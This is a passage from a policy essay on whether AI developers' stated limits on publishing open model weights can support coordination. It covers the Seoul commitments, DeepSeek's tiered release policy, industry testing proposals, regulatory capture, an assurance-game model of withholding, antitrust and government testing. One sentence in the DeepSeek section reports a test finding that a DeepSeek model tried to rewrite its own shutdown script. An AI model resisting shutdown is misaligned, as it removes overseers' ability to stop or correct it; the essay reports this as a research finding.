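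The moved baseline, commercial need and better safeguards are all possible explanations. The first two are hard to tell apart because either would lead Meta to publish version 1.2 in October and withhold Muse Wonder. As a model ages, rivals catch up with it, which lowers its marginal risk, and newer products replace it, which lowers its commercial value.

My best guess is that the April rating gave Meta a real reason to wait and commercial timing determined when the wait ended.

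Meta's handling of Muse Wonder should be more informative. If Meta publishes the model's weights as soon as a successor is on sale, whatever the risk rating, then release depends on the model's age. If Meta rates it high-risk and keeps it closed after it has stopped earning much, even though rivals offer similar models for download, the company will have given something up to keep to its limit for the first time.

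## Whether stated limits give coordination a common ground

Withholding a dangerous model protects few people if a rival publishes a similar one a month later, but it would protect far more if rivals withheld theirs too. Stated limits could help developers agree to do this, because they show in advance which models each developer considers too dangerous to publish.

An agreement to withhold would need five things:

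- a shared trigger, so that everyone means roughly the same by "too dangerous to publish"
- a shared test, so that two laboratories examining one model reach the same verdict
- a shared response, since withholding a model, delaying it and removing its dangerous abilities are different promises
- assurance that the others are keeping to the agreement
- an answer to outsiders, who may publish an equally dangerous model without having promised anything

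### What companies promised in Seoul

The nearest thing to a common promise is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how it would stay below them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risks enough. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so open developers that signed were promising to withhold the weights of such a model. The signatories included Meta, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, all of which publish weights.

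The companies agreed on a response but not on the threshold that would trigger it, because each would set its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they would settle their thresholds in time for the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that help people make biological and chemical weapons. The French summit, held in February 2025, produced no shared threshold.

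Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, had published safety frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All but Inflection publish weights. So the companies that had kept the promise mostly sell access to closed models, while most of the others would find a threshold hardest to follow. Zhipu (Z.ai) has since written its open-weight framework with Concordia AI.

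Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers, but could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024, together with Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei and others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two documents and saw enough agreement for an informal route to international rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the same pledge a perfect example of imagined convergence. The Chinese term for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for the control of information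 as well as for protection from accidents and weapons. Companies can easily sign a pledge this broad, but rivals can't learn from it which models a signatory would withhold.

### What the leading Chinese developers say about withholding

An agreement that left out the leading Chinese developers would cover little, since they publish the strongest open models. DeepSeek now has the most detailed limit of the four. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. DeepSeek reaffirms its commitment to open weights in the policy, but it will approve hosted access and publication of the weights separately, so it may approve a model for only one of them.

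DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, mitigation, tests without safeguards, consideration of a phased release, committee approval |
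| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented margin of safety below the red line |

Testers will remove the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers before they assess any model for publication. About a week before DeepSeek's policy came out, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

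A model's tier depends on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2, so it requires the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open model that scores 65, the DeepSeek model becomes L1 and requires neither. Even if the red lines stay fixed, whether DeepSeek has to compare its model with them depends on its rivals' releases. Few of DeepSeek's models are likely to be L3, since open models trail closed ones by months.

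Outsiders also have little to check. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its analysis of safety margins. The company does promise to state in each model card the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. She doubts whether companies will enforce such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

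In October 2026, Moonshot said that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and still planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot thereby at least admitted that an open model can be too good at hacking. How well the change protects anyone depends on whether fine-tuning can restore the lost ability. The company does not appear to have named a level at which it would withhold a model altogether.

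Alibaba has withheld a model without stating a limit. It launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 with closed weights, although it had released the weights of earlier flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company also announced safeguards against dangerous uses, but Alibaba does not seem to have presented the closed weights as one of them. A commercial decision like this keeps a strong model's weights out of circulation for now, but Alibaba could also reverse it for commercial reasons.

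Z.ai has a better record. It signed in Seoul, argued with Concordia AI for lower thresholds for open models, and released GLM-5.3 in stages.

Disclosure by all these companies is poor. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could find published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests in private, and many of the 857 models were probably too weak to need much testing. But a rival deciding whether to trust these developers can judge them only by what they publish.

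The Chinese government could impose a common rule, but it has not decided how strict to be. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, which many people took as permission to keep publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also asked for security and controllability in that speech. Chinese officials routinely insist on both goals and settle the conflict later.

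### "Close to a consensus"

In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei responded to the open letter and to accusations that the company wanted open weights banned. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

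His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, a danger that is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights. To counter it, he wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also worries about misuse and badly behaved models, and thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in both cases. For these risks, he proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He calls this idea "close to a consensus", citing the Trump administration's recent moves and "recent industry proposals".

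Amodei describes those proposals as covering the most capable models, open or closed, from any country, while exempting less capable ones from startups and academia. His description matches, almost phrase for phrase, the plan that Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had published two weeks earlier. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Industry would pay for most of it, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include representatives of open source. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market.

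Two other plans are similar. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. A week later, Anthropic called for independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and for government power to block dangerous ones, Quartz (2026) reported. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require testing before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

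The leading closed developers agree that somebody else should test their strongest models before release, but they disagree about who should decide. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals to existing institutions. Amodei wants something like the agency that certifies aircraft, with power to block a release from the first day. Hassabis wants a body like FINRA, which is funded by industry and regulates American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum, like the one for nuclear energy, that would use access to models and markets to make countries comply. The agreement also weakens when lawmakers write the details. In July OpenAI endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that lacked the six-monthly independent tests and civil penalties in the version Anthropic had supported, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

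Agreeing to test a model also falls short of agreeing to withhold it. A closed developer whose model fails a test can add filters and try again, while an open one may have to keep the weights private. None of these companies has proposed a test result at which every developer would keep its weights private.

The exemption for weaker models could also let dangerous open models escape testing. Hassabis would define "frontier" by benchmarks that the body regularly updates. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of biological ability in January and has to take the test. An open model that reaches the same level in July may not have to, because the benchmarks may have risen by then. Anthropic's threshold is fixed, but it is set in terms of computing power, and Amodei notes that distillation produces strong models with much less of it. A test meant to catch dangerous open models should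 apply from a fixed level of dangerous ability, even if the model is far behind the frontier.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many supporters of open weights suspect that the closed companies want rules that only they can afford to follow, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). Anthropic's refusal to sign the open letter in July 2026 revived the accusation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

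Andrew Ng's newsletter had made a related objection in May. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* welcomes a standard set of tests but argues that the market should produce them. It says that a government requirement to test models before release would slow American developers relative to foreign ones, and that large companies might use the requirement against open-source competitors.

In August Amodei defended Anthropic's approach on X, writing that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for their long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China ignored the rules. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s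 Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, sides with Amodei on the principle. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, although big chains find it easier to comply.

The exemptions answer the charge for a university or a small startup, but not for a developer of strong open models, the kind of competitor that closed companies have reason to fear. Such a developer would face the full test with fewer lawyers and safety staff than those companies have. Public money for testing open models would help, as would rules that give the tester a deadline. Neither would satisfy Howard, who objects to anyone having the power to keep a model from the public.

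Sacks was less hostile to testing than his August remarks suggest. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a month earlier he had said Hassabis's plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Mark Zuckerberg has offered to share unfinished models with the government. So some prominent supporters of openness accept outside testing, and the dispute is mainly over what happens when a model does badly in those tests.

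### Where the limits overlap and where they don't

| Requirement | What developers already have | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared trigger | Policies that cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | A common level of danger |
| Shared test | Government comparisons of models on the same cyber tests | An agreed method of worst-case fine-tuning, and common biology tests |
| Shared response | The Seoul promise not to deploy | A common choice between withholding, delaying and removing abilities |
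| Assurance | Some published reports | Outside checks before the weights come out |
| Answer to outsiders | Clauses that let individual companies relax | A joint plan |

The argument for common ground is that people can accept the same limit for different reasons. Amodei would withhold a model that helps people make pandemic viruses because he expects attackers to outpace defenders in biology, where new vaccines take years to reach everyone. Dries Buytaert would withhold it because control over a model may end once it is published. A company committed to openness might do so because one disaster could bring a general ban. The Chinese government also has a reason to, because a pandemic would reach China too. They don't have to agree about monopoly, AI takeover or the future of the software industry.

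Most developers could also sign on to a narrow limit without changing what they do, because the great majority of open models come nowhere near helping with a biological weapon. Signing can make their position clearer, too, since a company that has accepted a limit on pandemic weapons can oppose other restrictions without sounding as if it would publish any model at all.

Biology is the best candidate for a shared limit. DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all name biological weapons in their policies, and dangerous biological knowledge is easier to separate from ordinary uses than hacking ability is.

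Even for biology, developers do not share a single limit. OpenAI asks whether a model meaningfully helps novices, Meta asks whether it substantially contributes to a catastrophe, and DeepSeek compares it with other models before considering any red line. Two honest developers could therefore test the same model and reach opposite decisions.

Differences between developers' limits do more damage to coordination when limits lapse after a rival's release. Suppose three developers can each build a model that gives an attacker a 35% chance of success. Two of them would withhold anything above 20%, and the third anything above 40%. The third publishes its model, as its limit allows. If the other two regard an ability as harmless once someone has published it, they publish too. The highest limit then applies to everyone, and the stricter limits only delay the other two releases.

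Developers would also have to trust whoever runs the test. A Chinese company has little reason to accept CAISI's results after the US commerce secretary presented one of the agency's evaluations as a contest with adversaries. An open developer may be just as wary of a body that its closed competitors fund.

Compliance with a stated limit is easier to check than compliance with most agreements about AI, at least after release. A developer can't release weights to the public in secret, and once they are out, any laboratory can repeat the developer's tests. But by then nobody can recall the model. To check a model before its weights are published, outsiders need access to a hosted version. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after it appeared on Moonshot's service, which shows that a short wait can be enough for a first look. A promise to offer every strong model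 through an API for a month before publishing its weights would give outsiders time to test it, and developers could make that promise without first agreeing on a threshold.

### When withholding pays

A simple game shows how much confidence an agreement needs. Two developers each have a model that crosses a limit both have stated, and each decides whether to withhold or release it. Each number is the value of an outcome to the developer choosing, counting both its business and its concern about the harm.

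| | The other withholds | The other releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold | 4 | 0 |
| Release | 3 | 2 |

Two developers do best if both withhold the model, because they avoid a catastrophe and the backlash against open models that would follow. A developer that withholds alone gets nothing, since it loses its users and the danger arrives anyway. Withholding is the better choice if the other developer withholds (a payoff of 4 against 3), and releasing is better if the other releases (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

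Suppose one developer thinks the other will withhold with probability *p*. Withholding is then worth 4*p* on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Withholding is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so a developer that thinks its rival is only a little more likely than not to keep its word would still do better to release.

Now add an outsider who has promised nothing and publishes a comparable model with probability *q*. If that happens, withholding is worth 0 and releasing is worth 2, whatever the other developer does. Assume for the moment that the two developers trust each other completely:

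- Withholding is worth 4(1 − *q*).
- Releasing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, which is 3 − *q*.
- Withholding is better if 4 − 4*q* is more than 3 − *q*, so *q* has to be below one third.

If the developers are also unsure of each other, and the two uncertainties are independent, withholding is the better choice for each developer only when *p*(1 − *q*), the probability that everybody else will hold back, is above two thirds. With a 20% chance of an outside release, *p* has to be above 83%.

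Several outside companies that are each unlikely to publish can threaten an agreement as much as one that is likely to. If three outside companies each have an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 27%, and the agreement holds. A fourth such company raises that chance to 34%, and the agreement fails even between partners who trust each other completely.

The exact threshold depends on the numbers in the table, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example is a fair guide to who has to take part. If only American developers join an agreement, the outsiders are Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have already published stronger open models than any American company, so *q* is close to 1 for most abilities an American open model could reach. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same point about policy in general in *Import AI 465*. He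 writes that most ideas about AI safety assume a small number of companies that control access to their models, and that a release like Kimi K3 removes that control.

Whether an agreement to withhold a model holds depends as much on how long it lasts as on who joins. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each month of publishing a comparable model. The chance that one has done so is about 30% after seven months and 34% after eight. With the same payoffs, developers could sensibly agree to wait for seven months but not for eight. An agreement to delay is therefore much easier to sustain than an agreement never to publish. A delay may be all that defenders need to repair software, but it would help much less against biological weapons.

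The game also shows a benefit of clauses that let a limit lapse. Suppose a developer that has withheld may publish as soon as an outsider does, and gets 1 instead of 0 because it is late but not shut out. Withholding is then worth 4 − 3*q*, and is the better choice as long as *q* is below one half. The escape clause makes it easier to join the agreement at the start, but it also means that the first outside release ends the agreement for everyone.

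Stated limits, if sincere, help by showing that the developers are in this kind of game, where each prefers withholding together to releasing alone. A developer that cares only about revenue might value releasing alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then release whatever the other did, so assurances would not change its decision. Someone who believes that no capability justifies withholding weights would release too, though for better reasons.

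But an announcement is weak evidence of sincerity. Even a developer that intends to release gets a higher payoff if its rival withholds (3 rather than 2), so it has a reason to announce a limit anyway. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. If a developer lets a rival's preferred laboratory test its model, or keeps a profitable model closed after a bad result, others can reasonably raise their estimate of *p*.

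### Why competitors can't simply agree

Developers in an assurance game need to talk to one another, and in the United States that may be illegal. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis each responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

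Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested in the essay that the government mediate between the companies, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

The suit concerns the pace of development, not the publication of weights, and it may fail. But an agreement to withhold models could be harder to defend. Open models are free to use apart from the computing power, and they hold down the prices of closed ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic joined Meta and Amazon in agreeing which open models to withhold from the public, a court might see this as sellers of a paid product conspiring to remove a free one. The companies would have to show that they were preventing a catastrophe, and they would be relying on tests that outsiders often can't see.

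American law generally leaves a company free to decide on its own what to publish, so a limit that a developer states and follows by itself is fairly safe under antitrust law. A promise to withhold a model as long as named competitors do the same would protect people more, and it is the kind of promise the game requires. But it also looks much more like an agreement between competitors, which makes it legally riskier.

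### Testing by governments

A government can impose a common limit without any agreement among competitors. The subscribers suing the four companies do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If a law required every developer to submit strong models for testing and withhold those that failed, each would know that its American rivals faced the same rule. The law would set the trigger, the test and the response, and would provide much of the assurance.

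The United States has taken some steps in that direction. After the June executive order, officials began negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards that would set benchmarks and timelines for releases, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). In July the White House was also reviewing a plan for a standards body modeled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the body because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulating body.

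Oversight by a public agency would matter legally as well as politically. Hassabis suggests that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Without clear authority from the government, such coordination would be very similar to the conduct at issue in the lawsuit.

FINRA is a mixed precedent. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labelled none, although one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety organisation, wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear timetable for making Hassabis's tests mandatory.

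The existing government tester, CAISI, also has problems. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he used to work for Anthropic. Kahn reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in a struggle between departments. Its technical work can still be good, as the assessment of Kimi K3 was. But developers would be giving an office vulnerable to political pressure the power to stop their releases, and open developers would have to trust that closed companies were not influencing it.

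American rules also reach foreign developers only through the American market. A Chinese company would have to pass the test for models it sold in the United States, but it could still publish weights elsewhere. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raises the question of why China would heed an American standards body at all.

Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Sacks is sure that China will not accept the same constraints. DeepSeek's policy is modest evidence against his view, since a leading Chinese developer has now agreed in principle to keep some weights private. President Trump and Xi were preparing to discuss AI safety in September, when Hall (2026) wrote in *China's open AI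 models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that a developer's own safeguards achieve little once its weights are public.

The two countries could each test their own developers' models by a common procedure and tell the other which ones failed, without sharing a tester or revealing the dangerous answers. Each would still worry that the other was passing models it should have failed, but could check afterwards by testing the published weights. Hacking would be a difficult subject because both governments want that ability for their own agencies. A limit on models that help strangers make contagious viruses would be easier to agree on, since neither government has much use for such models.
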